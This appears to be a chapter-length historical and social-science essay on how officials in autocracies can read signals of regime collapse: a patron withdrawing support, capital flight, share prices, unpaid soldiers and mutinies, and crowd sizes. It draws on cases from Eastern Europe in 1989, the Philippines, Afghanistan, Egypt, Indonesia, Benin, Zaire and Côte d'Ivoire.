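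Soviet signals became harder to dismiss in the summer of 1989. In July Gorbachev told the Council of Europe that interference in the affairs of any state, including "friends and allies", was impermissible, and a Warsaw Pact summit in Bucharest officially revoked the Brezhnev Doctrine. Poland's communist president, Wojciech Jaruzelski, warned that neighbouring states would disapprove of a government led by the opposition movement Solidarity. Within days Gorbachev's ally Aleksandr Yakovlev contradicted Jaruzelski, saying that the matter was for the Poles alone. In August the Polish party leader, Mieczysław Rakowski, held out for more ministries. Gorbachev spoke to him by telephone for forty minutes, and Kramer records that Rakowski dropped the demand right after the call. Ceaușescu urged the other Warsaw Pact states to act jointly against Solidarity, and the Soviet Politburo refused. By September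 the East German leadership had seen Soviet leaders refuse a fellow communist government's request for help.

Kramer describes a collapse of morale among the hard-line leaders. They had admired the Chinese army's massacre of protesters in June but knew they would need at least tacit Soviet approval to copy it. When huge crowds gathered in Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces had to choose between the Chinese model and the Soviet advice not to use force, and they followed the advice, according to the National Security Archive (2009). Hertle gives more weight to the number of demonstrators, and the records are not enough to separate the two influences. Gorbachev later said, in RT's *380,000 Soviet troops in East Germany were told not to interfere*, that he had ordered the Soviet garrison to stay out of events. The troops did stay in their barracks, but his memory of his own orders may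 be unreliable, since the transcripts contradict his claim that he told the allies as early as 1985 that they were on their own.

East Germany's need for credit also discouraged the use of force. At the end of October, after the Politburo had replaced Erich Honecker with Egon Krenz as leader, its economists calculated that the country would have to either cut living standards by 25 to 30% or get new West German credit. Violence against protesters would have ruined the chance of credit.

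Krenz flew to Moscow on 1 November. In the East German minutes (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1989), he told Gorbachev that he had been touched by an anniversary slogan in the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, "greetings to the socialist countries". He was looking for reassurance in a slogan even though a Soviet army was stationed in his country. In the Soviet minutes (University of Maryland, *Soviet Record of Conversation*, 1989), Gorbachev asked whether Krenz was in danger of falling behind the reforms and reminded him that "to be behind is always to lose". A few weeks earlier, Soviet officials had told Krenz's colleague Kurt Hager that they hoped very much that East Germany would overcome its problems (record also held by the Roy Rosenzweig Center). An official who remembered 1953, when Soviet troops put down an uprising in East Germany, could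 have noticed that the Soviets were now offering good wishes instead of help.

### The telephone calls to Marcos

In the Philippines, the most important defections came before the United States withdrew its support from Marcos. Marcos claimed victory in the election of 7 February 1986, and a week later the White House blamed his party for most of the fraud but did not yet withdraw support. On 22 February the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the acting armed forces chief, Fidel Ramos, broke with him. The Philippine Diary Project's *Saturday, February 22, 1986* (1986) reproduces Reagan's diary for that weekend, which records that the two men had taken some troops with them and that civilians had blocked the tanks Marcos sent. That Sunday Reagan approved a letter begging Marcos not to use force. The White House also announced that it could not continue military aid if Marcos used it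 against the rebels, so every officer still with him knew that the army might lose its supplier if it attacked.

The State Department's message to resign came early on Monday, 24 February, Washington time. The Los Angeles Times' *Pivotal Phone Talks With Senator* reports Laxalt's account of what followed. Marcos telephoned Laxalt to ask whether the message was valid, and Laxalt said that it was. Marcos proposed to share power, which Laxalt thought impractical. Laxalt called back after seeing Reagan. It was the middle of the night in Manila, and Marcos feared that rebels would storm the palace. He had also heard that American navy ships were coming up the river to help them. No such landing took place, but within a few hours, losing American support had made him believe that the United States could have joined the rebels.

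Marcos then asked whether he should step down. In UPI's (1986) account, Laxalt replied, "I'm talking to you only for myself," and advised him to "cut and cut cleanly". After a very long pause, Marcos said he was very disappointed.

Laxalt's advice was less personal than it sounded. Reagan's diary for that day, which appears in the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Reagan and the fall of Marcos, 1986*, records that he and his advisers had agreed to tell Marcos that Reagan recommended he step down. According to a photographic record at the Reagan Library (1986), Laxalt spoke to Marcos from the office of John Poindexter, the national security adviser, who was also on the line. Presenting the recommendation as friendly advice let Reagan avoid giving orders to another head of state, and Marcos could still recognise the answer. By the next day Marcos and his family were at Clark, an American air base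 in the Philippines.

The armed forces chief, Fabian Ver, had wanted to attack the rebels, but Marcos had refused. The officers around Marcos did not need to hear the calls to know the American position, because the White House had already said in public that only a peaceful transition could end the crisis. Most of the damage to the army had been done by then, so the American message can explain when Marcos left much better than why Enrile and Ramos rebelled. Criticism of the election may have influenced their earlier decision. In an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *In Our Image*, Marcos said that the Americans had favoured what he was doing until that February.

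### Najibullah after the Soviet troops left

The Soviet Union withdrew its support for the Afghan government in stages, so the effect of losing troops can be compared with the effect of losing supplies. The last Soviet soldiers left on 15 February 1989. A declassified American intelligence estimate from March 1988 had wrongly predicted that President Najibullah's government would not last long after they left, even with continued Soviet aid. His army held the eastern city of Jalalabad against a large rebel offensive in 1989, and in March 1990 his security forces defeated a coup by his own defence minister, Shahnawaz Tanai. Soviet aircraft and convoys kept delivering food, fuel and weapons, commonly estimated to be worth about $3 billion a year.

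In September 1991 the American and Soviet governments agreed to stop arming the sides they backed in Afghanistan from 1 January 1992. The Soviet Union broke up in December. Unlike the Soviet decision of 1989, the agreement was public and had a date, so Afghan commanders had more than three months to consider what would happen when the deliveries ended. Some commanders could also check whether supplies were still arriving. General Abdul Momin, for example, commanded the garrison at Hairatan, the river port through which much of the Soviet aid entered the country.

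Early in 1992 Najibullah tried to replace Momin, a Tajik, with an officer from his own ethnic group, the Pashtuns. Momin refused to go. Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Uzbek general whose large militia guarded much of the north in return for money and arms from Kabul, sided with him. Dostum allied with the rebel commander Ahmad Shah Massoud, and in March their forces took Mazar-i-Sharif, the main northern city. On 18 March, eleven weeks after the deadline for ending arms deliveries, Najibullah announced that he would hand power to an interim government. When he tried to fly out of Kabul in April, Dostum's men stopped him at the airport, and he took refuge with the United Nations.

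The loss of Soviet supplies explains the timing of Dostum's defection better than the ethnic quarrel does. Commanders from different groups had quarrelled with Kabul for years, and Najibullah could usually buy them back while the supplies lasted. By 1992 he had much less to offer, and Dostum had good reason to secure a place with the likely winners.

### Do patrons keep governments in power?

Some cases of withdrawn support are memorable because the governments fell. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey 2020) covers all autocratic regimes that were clients of a great power between 1946 and 2010. Support from the United States, France or Britain had no association with regime survival, but Soviet support reduced the risk of collapse.

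Casey attributes the difference to military coups. The Soviet Union imposed effective coup prevention on its clients, while the Western powers left theirs exposed to their own armies. The Soviet approach usually placed party officials in army units and used secret police to spy on officers. Najibullah had run such a police force before he became president, and it may have helped him survive Tanai's coup. In Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), Casey also argues that Western aid created the conditions for armies to seize power.

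If American sponsorship did not protect governments on average, its loss should be weaker evidence of collapse than officials tend to assume. However, Casey compares kinds of sponsorship and does not measure what happens in the weeks after a patron leaves. The average could also hide opposite effects, since American aid might strengthen both a government against rebels and the army that later removes it. The Soviet result has another possible explanation, because several Soviet clients had Soviet troops on their soil and one-party rule before any crisis began.

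A patron may stop supporting a president but keep supporting his generals, so an official in a Western client state has reason to ask how the patron would view a coup. A general who learns that the patron still supports the generals has a safer way to abandon the president than a deputy minister does.

### Mixed messages to the Shah

American officials sent Iran conflicting messages in 1978 and 1979. In early November 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, telephoned the Shah to assure him of full support. By the Shah's account, when he asked the American ambassador, William Sullivan, about this assurance, Sullivan could not confirm it. Sullivan had meanwhile begun warning his government to prepare for the Shah's fall. When a reporter asked on 7 December whether the Shah could survive, Carter said, "I don't know. I hope so."

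In January 1979 Carter sent General Robert Huyser to Tehran to persuade Iran's military commanders to stay in the country and back the new prime minister, Shapour Bakhtiar. The American ambassador, William Sullivan, thought Bakhtiar had no chance. The commanders heard one American urge them to hold firm while another sought terms with the opposition. The Shah left on 16 January, and on 11 February the commanders declared the army neutral, which brought down Bakhtiar's government.

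Mixed messages are poor evidence because a patron has reasons to profess support whatever it expects. If patrons profess support in 85% of crises that the government survives and in 70% of those that it does not, the likelihood ratio for collapse is 0.82, and a profession of support should lower a 20% estimate of collapse only to 17%. A president's public doubt is much rarer and deserves more weight, especially when he still wants the client to survive. The mixed messages also made it harder for the generals to act together, because even one who believed Brzezinski could not be sure that his colleagues did.

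### Cuba, and the question of cause

Cuba's government lost Soviet support almost as completely as Najibullah's did. Its subsidies ended, and the economy shrank by about a third between 1989 and 1993. People rioted in Havana in August 1994. Yet no senior general broke with the regime, and Fidel Castro stayed in power until he fell ill in 2006.

Castro's army had won power without Soviet troops and did not need them to control Cubans, so their departure did little to endanger the government. Many Cuban officials, like the police commander, also had no safe exit, because the likely successors included exiles in Florida who wanted their property back. In 1989 Castro's government had executed Arnaldo Ochoa, its most celebrated general, after a trial for drug trafficking, and other officers could take this as a warning.

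When a patron withdraws because it expects its client to lose, the government would often have fallen anyway, so the withdrawal looks more powerful than it was. Reagan's advice to Marcos is partly an example. The rebellion by Enrile and Ramos helped produce that advice, so an official who had already lowered his estimate of Marcos's chances because of the rebellion should not have counted the American message as fully independent evidence. The same doubt applies to the collapses in Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024.

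The end of Soviet aid is a better test because it resulted mainly from events in the Soviet Union rather than from forecasts about particular clients. The governments of Afghanistan and Ethiopia fell, but those of Cuba, Vietnam, Laos and North Korea survived, so losing aid was evidently not enough to bring down a government. Most of the survivors had come to power through their own wars. North Korea is an exception, because Soviet occupiers installed its ruling family.

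Eastern Europe suggests that news of a patron's withdrawal can weaken a regime by itself. The Soviet Politburo had abandoned its allies months before they fell, and for a time they governed much as before. Its members kept the decision secret because they expected it to demoralise the allied leaders. Kramer's account of the summer and autumn, when those leaders worked out what had been decided, supports that expectation. A patron that wants its client to survive therefore has a reason to hide its pessimism, and officials who wait for an announcement may be among the last to learn that support has ended.

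## Capital flight and unpaid salaries

Capital flight, the movement of money out of a country by people who fear losing it if it stays, gives officials a clue to what rich and well-informed people privately expect. It is harder to hide than pessimism among leaders, which the Soviet Politburo could keep secret for months in 1989. Unpaid salaries are a clue to how much the state can still do. The two signals can differ, because a government may lose the confidence of its wealthiest supporters while it still has years of revenue ahead.

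### Who moves money, and when

Moving a fortune abroad is a costly signal, since the owner pays fees, sells property in a hurry and may attract the secret police. But he could lose far more by keeping it at home. Suppose a businessman would lose half his wealth if the government fell, and would spend 5% of it on moving the money. He gains on average by moving it if the chance of collapse is above 10%. The deputy minister gains from defecting only if the chance is above 48%. She can infer from his transfer only that he thinks the chance is above 10%, which she may already believe.

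Money abroad also changes its owner's payoffs. If a Swiss account raises a minister's payoff from −10 to −4 when he stays with a government that falls, his break-even probability of the government falling rises from 0.48 to 0.63, and he can stay loyal for longer. If the account also improves the outcome of a failed defection by the same amount, his break-even probability is 0.46, close to the original. Moving savings abroad is therefore not necessarily a sign that a minister is about to defect.

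Most officials never see money leaving the country. Exporters can keep it abroad by understating their prices on invoices, and relatives can carry out cash. Officials and researchers therefore often look at share prices, which fall when investors expect a firm to earn less. These prices reflect the guesses of many people, some of them uninformed, but anyone can read them in a newspaper.

### Share prices in Egypt

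Acemoglu, Hassan and Tahoun (2018), in *The power of the street*, studied 177 firms that were listed on Egypt's stock exchange when protests against President Hosni Mubarak began in January 2011. Some owed part of their profits to monopolies and cheap state loans that came through his National Democratic Party, so their shareholders had a particular reason to care who governed.

To find these firms, the researchers compared a list of 6,000 prominent party members, which activists had posted online after Mubarak fell, with the names of each firm's directors and large shareholders at the start of 2011. They found matches in 22 firms. They classed another 33 as connected to the military because holding companies under its control owned shares in them. A long search found one link to the Muslim Brotherhood, the main Islamist movement, which had worked underground for most of its existence. The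 researchers instead used 13 firms that data companies classed as run on Islamic principles, a much weaker sign of a political tie. The remaining firms were the comparison group.

Over nine trading days, the party's firms lost about 13% of their value, or $2.8 billion, relative to the comparison group, after allowing for differences in size, debt, industry and past sensitivity to the market and to unrest. The whole market fell by about 20%, so an official who looked only at the main index would have missed this politically important difference. No such gap appeared in seven earlier periods of the same length, or around the main political shocks of 2010.

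The nine trading days stretch from the first large demonstration on 25 January to 30 March because the exchange closed in the first week of protest and resumed regular trading only on 23 March. Mubarak resigned on 11 February, while it was closed, so the 13% cannot be divided into parts before and after his resignation. Egyptian officials had no share prices to consult during the two weeks in which the army was deciding what to do with him.

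Acemoglu and colleagues also estimated the number of protesters in Cairo's Tahrir Square for each day until the end of July 2013. A program searched 102 English-language newspapers for reports of the crowd and turned phrases such as "tens of thousands" into numbers. The estimate for each day is the median across newspapers, or zero if fewer than three of them reported a protest. The estimates are about 5,000 people for 25 January 2011 and more than 500,000 for 1, 8 and 11 February.

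A protest of 500,000 people was associated with a fall of about 0.8% in the share prices of firms connected to whoever was in power, relative to unconnected firms. The losses shifted to the military's firms once the generals replaced Mubarak. The pattern held when days around changes of government were excluded. Future protests did not predict current share prices, which makes it less likely that the connected firms were already losing value for some other reason. Firms connected to rival groups did not gain, so investors seem to have expected the connected firms' privileges to shrink rather than pass to others.

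A 0.8% loss would mean little to an official. If investors thought the government's fall would cost its favoured firms 13% of their value, a 0.8% loss would roughly correspond to a rise of about six percentage points in the chance of a fall, say from 20% to 26%. The actual rise was probably smaller. The 13% may understate the full cost of a fall, because some investors will have seen it coming. The researchers also think that protests cut the value of connections even when nobody expected a change of government, because a ruler who fears more protests has to be more careful about favouring his friends. The daily figures are also of little use for studying Mubarak's own crisis, because the exchange was shut and the study had to assign all the protests from 28 January to 29 March to a single trading day.

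The researchers also collected about 311 million tweets by Egyptian users. They counted hashtags that mentioned Tahrir Square, and retweets of opposition leaders, which they took as a measure of general discontent. More hashtags on one day predicted more protesters on the next, but neither measure had any direct effect on the value of connected firms, whether or not the researchers took crowd size into account. "You only see things moving when people go and protest in the street," Hassan told Chicago Booth Review (2014).

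The difference in risk would explain this. Egyptians risked little by retweeting an opposition leader, while the police could beat or arrest anyone they found in the square. Everyone in Cairo could also see the crowd, which the researchers suggest may have turned discontent into common knowledge. Another explanation they mention is that their Twitter measures contain more error than their crowd counts. The accounts came from a list of people who tweeted in the summer of 2013, so the figures for 2011 leave out anyone who had given up Twitter by then. The result is still a reason for officials to be cautious about judging a crisis by angry posts. Even large crowds had a smaller effect on prices when the people retweeting the opposition changed from day to day, which suggests that investors paid attention to whether the opposition would last.

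The study found very little change in company insiders' net purchases of their own firms' shares, before or after Mubarak fell, so insiders did not appear to be trading on secret knowledge. The firms changed sides only once the winner was clear. A year into military rule, their boards had fewer members from Mubarak's party and more with military titles.

### Rumours in Jakarta and secrets in Washington

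Investors in Indonesia had earlier reacted to rumours about President Suharto's health. He had ruled since the 1960s, and his children and old friends owned some of the country's largest companies. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, Fisman used a Jakarta consulting firm's ratings of how much each of the 25 largest business groups depended on political connections, from one (least) to five (most). He followed 79 of the groups' listed companies through six episodes between 1995 and 1997 in which investors heard that Suharto was ill.

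In every episode, the more dependent companies lost more. In July 1996, for example, each step up the dependence scale went with an extra loss of almost one percentage point, so the most dependent companies fell nearly four points more than the least dependent. The gap was also wider when the whole market fell further on a rumour.

None of these rumours ended Suharto's rule, so Fisman had to estimate how Suharto's sudden death would have affected share prices. He asked investment bankers in Jakarta, who most often said the market would drop by 20%. With that figure, his equation gives a gap in returns of about 23 percentage points between the companies most and least dependent on Suharto. Other researchers often cite this as the share of a firm's value that came from connections, but it depends on the bankers' guess and on applying the equation to a much larger fall than those he used to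 estimate it.

The pattern disappeared when Suharto lost power in May 1998. Shares in his children's companies fell steeply in the first months of that year, but Fisman found no systematic relationship between a company's dependence on Suharto and its losses. The currency had collapsed and there were riots. Trading was so thin that a few people could move prices, and many investors had long expected a change. It was also unclear how much would change, because the new president, B. J. Habibie, was Suharto's long-standing ally. Share prices of connected companies had been a good gauge of the danger to Suharto when the danger was small, but the Jakarta market, like the Egyptian exchange, stopped being informative when officials most needed it.

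Share prices can also reflect secret plans for a coup. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) examines multinational companies that had lost property to foreign governments and stood to get it back if a US-backed coup succeeded. When American officials secretly authorised such a coup, the share price of a company that had lost everything in the country rose by an average of 9% over four days, and by more than 13% over sixteen. More of the total rise came after these authorisations than at the time of the coups themselves. Someone who knew about the top-secret decisions was probably trading on them or talking to people who did.

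An official in the target country could have noticed the rise in share prices, but she would have had trouble interpreting it. Dube and colleagues knew which days to examine because the government later declassified documents that dated the authorisations. Without those dates, a rise in a fruit or copper company's shares might have seemed to reflect a good harvest or a new contract. A decision to attempt a coup is also a weaker signal than a successful coup.

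### Exchange rates and prediction markets

More people watch the exchange rate than any share price, and shopkeepers and taxi drivers often know the current rate. The street rate, which people pay for dollars outside the banks, is usually the useful figure. If the official rate is 100 to the dollar and the street rate goes from 120 to 300 in a week, many people want to move their money out of the country and cannot do so legally.

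A currency can fall for many reasons unrelated to who will govern next month, such as a drop in the oil price, new sanctions or a central bank that prints money. When Indonesia let the rupiah float in August 1997, the companies Suharto favoured did no worse than others in the following days, according to Fisman. Investors were worried about the whole economy and not, at that moment, about Suharto in particular. Iran's currency sank in 2025 without splitting the leadership. A fixed exchange rate can instead hide a government's financial trouble. Benin's government was close to bankruptcy in 1989, but the country used the CFA franc, a currency shared with its neighbours and tied to the French franc, so officials would have seen no warning in the exchange rate.

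Prediction markets seem to give officials the probability that a leader will fall by a certain date. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, for example, $1 if a president loses office by the end of June. A price of 20 cents implies a chance of roughly 20%. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, traders could bet in this way on whether Saddam Hussein would be out of power by a given month. Sometimes the price reflects inside knowledge. In January 2026, an anonymous account on the site Polymarket won about $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before American forces seized him.

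Most contracts of this kind have few traders, so it takes little money to move their prices. If the offers to sell between 10 and 50 cents total 100,000 contracts at an average price of 30 cents, a buyer can spend $30,000 to raise the apparent chance of collapse from 10% to 50%, past the deputy minister's break-even point. Other traders should sell once they notice, but in a crisis they may assume that the buyer knows something. Spreading a false report might have the same effect at no cost.

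Even a price that no one has manipulated needs careful reading. Most traders are foreigners who follow the same news as the official, so a jump after a broadcast she has already seen gives her little new information. The contract's wording also matters. A bet on Suharto's departure in May 1998 would have paid out in full, even though his ally took over and many of his ministers had little reason to have changed sides.

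### From a missed payday to an order nobody gives

Soldiers know directly when their salaries go unpaid, without needing a market to interpret it. A missed payday is almost a public signal within the army, because all the soldiers in a barracks go unpaid on the same day and each knows that the others did too.

An army rarely collapses after one missed payday. Soldiers borrow, take second jobs and sell fuel, and some begin to rob civilians at roadblocks. Absences increase, so a battalion of 600 on paper may have 350 who turn up, and its trucks may not start. The commander knows this better than the president does and has reasons to conceal it, particularly if he has been keeping part of the pay himself.

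A commander whose troops have gone unpaid may receive a dangerous order, perhaps to clear a square full of demonstrators. If his men refuse in front of one another, he loses his authority over them for good, so he may avoid testing them by reporting that the road is blocked or asking for written instructions. The government cannot tell from such an excuse whether the commander or his troops have become unreliable, but other commanders whose men have also gone unpaid can guess.

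The odds are worse when an operation needs several units. If it takes three battalions and each has a 90% chance of obeying, all three will obey 73% of the time, provided that they decide independently. If each has a 60% chance, all three will obey only 22% of the time. But battalions that have missed the same payday do not decide independently. In the extreme case, where they all obey or all refuse together, the chance that the operation goes ahead rises from 22% to 60%, but the chance that all three refuse rises from 6% to 40%.

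### Benin and Zaire

Mathieu Kérékou, an army officer, had ruled Benin since a coup in 1972 and had declared it a Marxist-Leninist state. By 1989 the state banks had failed, largely because they had lent to people close to the government who did not repay. The government owed civil servants and teachers several months' salary and, according to accounts of the crisis, was behind on army pay as well. Students went on strike over unpaid grants, and teachers and officials joined them.

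Kérékou had survived several plots and still commanded the army, but he could not be sure that his unpaid soldiers would put down protests by teachers who were also unpaid. In December 1989 he gave up Marxism-Leninism and agreed to a national conference with his opponents. In February 1990 the delegates declared the conference sovereign, which in effect took over his power to govern, and he accepted. He lost a presidential election the following year.

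Benin is the clearest example of unpaid salaries bringing down a government, although other factors contributed. France and the other donors had the money to pay the arrears but wanted reforms first, so the government faced unpaid salaries and outside pressure at the same time. Kérékou also had a tolerable exit, since the new leaders did not put him on trial. A ruler with the police commander's prospects might have tried using the army anyway. The bank failures also show how the same evidence can be counted twice. Insiders took money out of the banks that the state could then not use for wages, so an official who noticed the insiders' wealth and then the late salaries had seen two results of the same theft.

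Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had similar arrears but a very different timetable. In September 1991 paratroopers angry about their pay mutinied at Kinshasa's airport and began looting, and much of the city joined in. France and Belgium sent troops to evacuate foreigners. President Mobutu Sese Seko had been in power for almost 26 years, and it was reasonable to think he would fall. He made opposition leader Étienne Tshisekedi prime minister and dismissed him within weeks, but stayed in power himself.

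In January 1993 the government paid soldiers with a new banknote of five million zaires. Tshisekedi, then prime minister for the second time, had declared the note worthless, and traders refused to take it, so the soldiers could not buy food with their pay. They rioted, and Mobutu's much better paid presidential guard suppressed them. Hundreds of people died.

Mobutu did not lose power until May 1997, after rebels with Rwandan and Ugandan support crossed the country in about seven months. Much of his army fled from them, looting towns on the way. An official who left in September 1991 because the soldiers were unpaid would have correctly judged the army unreliable, but would have left more than five years before Mobutu fell.

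The delay fits Tyson and Smith's model, in which a government survives the loss of most of its supporters if few opponents rebel. Unpaid wages drive supporters away, but officials cannot tell from them whether a strong challenger will appear, and in Zaire none did until 1996.

### Strikes for pay and changes of side

Soldiers firing in the air over late wages look much like soldiers attempting a coup, especially to officials inside a ministry. Schiel, Powell and Faulkner (2022), in *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018*, define a mutiny as collective insubordination by troops whose main goal is something other than political power. They found 159 in Africa over that period, nine of which they marked as less certain. Mutinies became more frequent after the Cold War and rarely turned into coups.

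Maggie Dwyer, who has interviewed dozens of former mutineers, thinks most mutinies are a way of talking to superiors who do not otherwise listen. Her *Tactical Communication* reviewed 66 cases in West and Central Africa between 1960 and 2012 and found similar tactics across very different countries. The most common ones all helped to open a dialogue with the leadership. On this view, soldiers who take over a radio station to read out their grievances still accept the government as the body that can address them, and they expect to continue serving it.

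In January 2017, soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire seized Bouaké, the second-largest city, and demanded bonuses, higher pay and better living conditions. The revolt spread to at least eight more cities. The government promised about 8,500 men the equivalent of $19,000 each, in a country where annual income per head was about $1,400, but more mutinies followed. Special forces mutinied in February because the first agreement had left them out. Thousands of soldiers took to the streets again after a sergeant speaking for the mutineers announced that they would give up the rest of the money. A fourth mutiny, over unpaid bonuses, broke out in December. The president stayed in office throughout.

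A demand for pay is weak evidence of what mutineers intend, because soldiers with almost any purpose make one. *Mutiny in Côte d'Ivoire* describes requests for better pay as nearly ubiquitous in that country's mutinies, and also links the 2017 mutinies to former rebels in the ranks who were loyal to particular leaders. If soldiers demand money in nearly every mutiny, including those that become coups, the demand barely helps elites predict which mutinies will become coups.

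Elites can better judge how serious a mutiny is by looking at who joins it and whether talks continue. Mutinies generally come from the lower ranks and coups from senior officers, according to the scholarly forum ISSF, so a colonel joining a mutiny is a stronger warning of a coup than many more privates joining. In December 1999, about 50 Ivorian soldiers protested in Abidjan over bonuses for peacekeeping abroad. Talks failed, and the protest became the coup that removed President Henri Konan Bédié. In Mali in 2012, a local mutiny at the Kati barracks escalated when Captain Amadou Sanogo and his supporters went to the capital and quickly overthrew the government.

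Soldiers who mutiny may not know that their officers are planning a coup. When troops left the front for Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, in 1992, the enlisted men told Dwyer that they had gone to mutiny, not to take power. The officers described the mutiny as a ruse to bring the men along. An official who questioned the men on the road would have heard an honest answer and wrongly concluded that no coup was under way.

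Researchers disagree about whether mutinies predict coups. Schiel and colleagues found that coups are more likely after mutinies, while The Broker's *Bringing stability elsewhere taking instability home* reports that mutinies did not predict coups in Dwyer's data. Schiel and colleagues' result deserves somewhat more weight because they cover the whole continent and found 35 additional cases within the region and years that Dwyer studied. Even so, poverty and bad officers could cause both mutinies and coups, in which case paying the soldiers would do little to prevent a coup.

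Neither count can show how often unpaid soldiers go over to the enemy. Schiel and colleagues sensibly exclude desertions, because deserters want nothing more from the army. For example, they reject a mutiny that another database recorded in April 1997, during Mobutu's last weeks, because the soldiers of the 21st Brigade had in fact deserted and declared common cause with the rebels. This was the most important kind of event for an official in Kinshasa, but the data exclude it.

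### Money that leaves for years, and guards who are always paid

Capital can flee for decades without a collapse. Mobutu kept money and villas in Europe for much of his rule, and for twenty years they were a false sign that he was about to leave. In 2014, the year it annexed Crimea, Russia had a net private capital outflow of about $150 billion, and Vladimir Putin is still president. Rich Russians could earn money at home and store it abroad as insurance, without believing that the government would fall soon.

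A steady outflow is therefore weak evidence, much like generals' grumbling. A change in who is moving money should count for more. For example, the president's relatives might start selling their houses after always keeping their money at home. If such sales were three times as likely before a collapse as otherwise, they would raise an official's estimate of the chance of collapse from 20% to 43%. The official also has to consider other reasons for the sales, such as a new tax or the threat of foreign sanctions.

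Unpaid salaries are a less useful signal when a government pays only its security forces. North Korea gave its army priority during the famine of the 1990s, when state food rationing for ordinary people broke down, and no general overthrew the ruling family. Mobutu also gave his guard priority, and it saved him in 1993. Unpaid teachers and nurses in such countries show that the state is poor, which officials already know, but are weak evidence of whether troops will obey. Missed wages are a more useful signal when they affect the units the government would stop paying last.

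Selective pay is risky because soldiers outside the favoured units know what the guards receive. If their own pay is small and late, they may stay in their barracks when the guards need help, and a presidential guard is seldom large enough to hold a whole country alone. Mobutu's guard defeated looters in Kinshasa in 1993 but did not stop the rebels in 1997.

A sudden military pay rise is an ambiguous signal because it shows both that the government still has money, or can print it, and that it doubts its soldiers. On 4 December 2024, with rebels advancing through Syria, President Bashar al-Assad ordered a 50% increase for career soldiers. He fled the country four days later, before most of them could have received it.

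## The size of crowds

A large crowd can force a government to find out whether its soldiers will obey. It also shows officials how many people will risk a beating or a prison sentence to march against the government. A secret poll might show that most of the capital dislikes the government, but it couldn't show this, because complaining to a pollster carries little risk.

Lohmann's 1997 review *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* draws this contrast between survey answers and costly action. The book under review was by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues, who surveyed 1,300 citizens of Leipzig in late 1990 about the 1989 protests. Many said they had believed that their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objected that they already knew the protests had succeeded and might have answered differently after a failure. Opp replied that the surveys showed protesters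 had overestimated their chance of success. If he is right, officials should treat a crowd as evidence of what people will risk and be more cautious about using it to predict which side will win.

Everyone in the city centre can see the crowd and see others watching it, which may be why share prices in Cairo responded to crowds and not to tweets. A crowd's size also limits what the police can do. They can arrest 500 demonstrators in an evening but not 70,000, so their commander must either let the larger crowd pass or order violence on a scale that may kill people his men know. Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), argue that soldiers and police are more willing to disobey when demonstrators are unarmed, because armed rebels threaten their lives and might kill or torture those who surrender.

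### Leipzig, September to November 1989

The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig grew out of prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* puts the 4 September gathering at around 1,200 people. Lohmann counts thirteen consecutive Mondays of demonstrations, from 25 September to 18 December. Up to 20,000 people marched on 2 October, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 2, 1989*, and about 70,000 on 9 October, roughly one in eight of the city's residents. European History Online's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989* gives 120,000 for 16 October, and German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* estimates 250,000 for the following week. Lohmann puts the peak at more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened. Different people made these estimates, so growth rates calculated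 from them are rough.

On 9 October the local leaders in Leipzig had to decide whether to stop the march. They knew that the crowd had pushed through a police chain in front of the Reformed Church a week earlier. Officers with helmets, shields, batons and dogs had then used more force against the marchers near St Thomas' Church than the city had yet seen that autumn. The party newspaper had called the demonstrators hooligans, and on 6 October it printed a letter from a militia commander who promised to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. Rumours spread that hospitals were preparing for casualties. People had heard all this, yet more than three times as many came as the week before.

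The leaders had about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen, or one for every nine marchers. They did not know whether Berlin would support them if they opened fire. Honecker wanted an end to the demonstrations, but nobody had told them what to do about a crowd of this size. Helmut Hackenberg, who was running the district party while its leader was ill, telephoned Egon Krenz for instructions. Krenz promised to call back, but did so only after the danger had passed. Meanwhile three other party secretaries had joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two other local figures in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the centre. Hackenberg let the police pull back.

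Historians cannot separate the effect of the crowd from the effects of the silence in Berlin, the appeal and the Soviet advice against force. Its size had not saved the uprising of June 1953, which by Lohmann's figure drew 500,000 East Germans, more than ever marched in Leipzig on one day.

### Turnout compared with expectations

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann studies 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 and interprets them as a cascade that made public what people had known only privately about the regime. In her theory, the political effect of a protest depends much more on the difference between actual and expected turnout than on the raw number.

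Suppose that after the police violence of 2 October an official thought a march of more than 50,000 people would follow in 60% of crises that end in collapse and 15% of those that do not. Such a march has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it would raise an estimated 20% chance of collapse to 50%. A march of 30,000 would lower the estimate to about 10%, even if it would alarm someone who had expected no protest. An opposition leader who promises a million marchers and gets 200,000 may therefore have helped the government. A movement can also fade soon after its largest march, once everybody expects hundreds of thousands and fewer come.

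Who turns up matters because the most committed opponents would march whatever they had recently seen or heard. An official learns little when the usual thousand activists appear. A moderate, such as a nurse who has never protested before, marches only if her own experience of the government has been bad enough to outweigh the danger. The number of moderates in a crowd is therefore a rough count of bad experiences that people had kept to themselves.

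An empty street is hard to interpret, because the same people with the same grievances might or might not protest. Lohmann gives an example of ten people who would all gain from a new government, which they can get only if at least three of them protest. Each knows only her own cost of protesting, which is equally likely to be anything between zero and the full value of the new government. If everybody acts sensibly and expects the others to do the same, each person's chance of protesting could be zero, 3.6% or 28%. The chance that at least three protest is then zero, 0.5% or 57%.

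Crowds should reveal most where people had the least chance to learn what others thought. The Monkey Cage's *Information Cascades and the Iranian Protests* (2009) suggests that Iran was less prone to information cascades than East Germany, because reformist newspapers and a less restricted civil society had already given Iranians some idea of what others thought.

### Why elites overreact to protests

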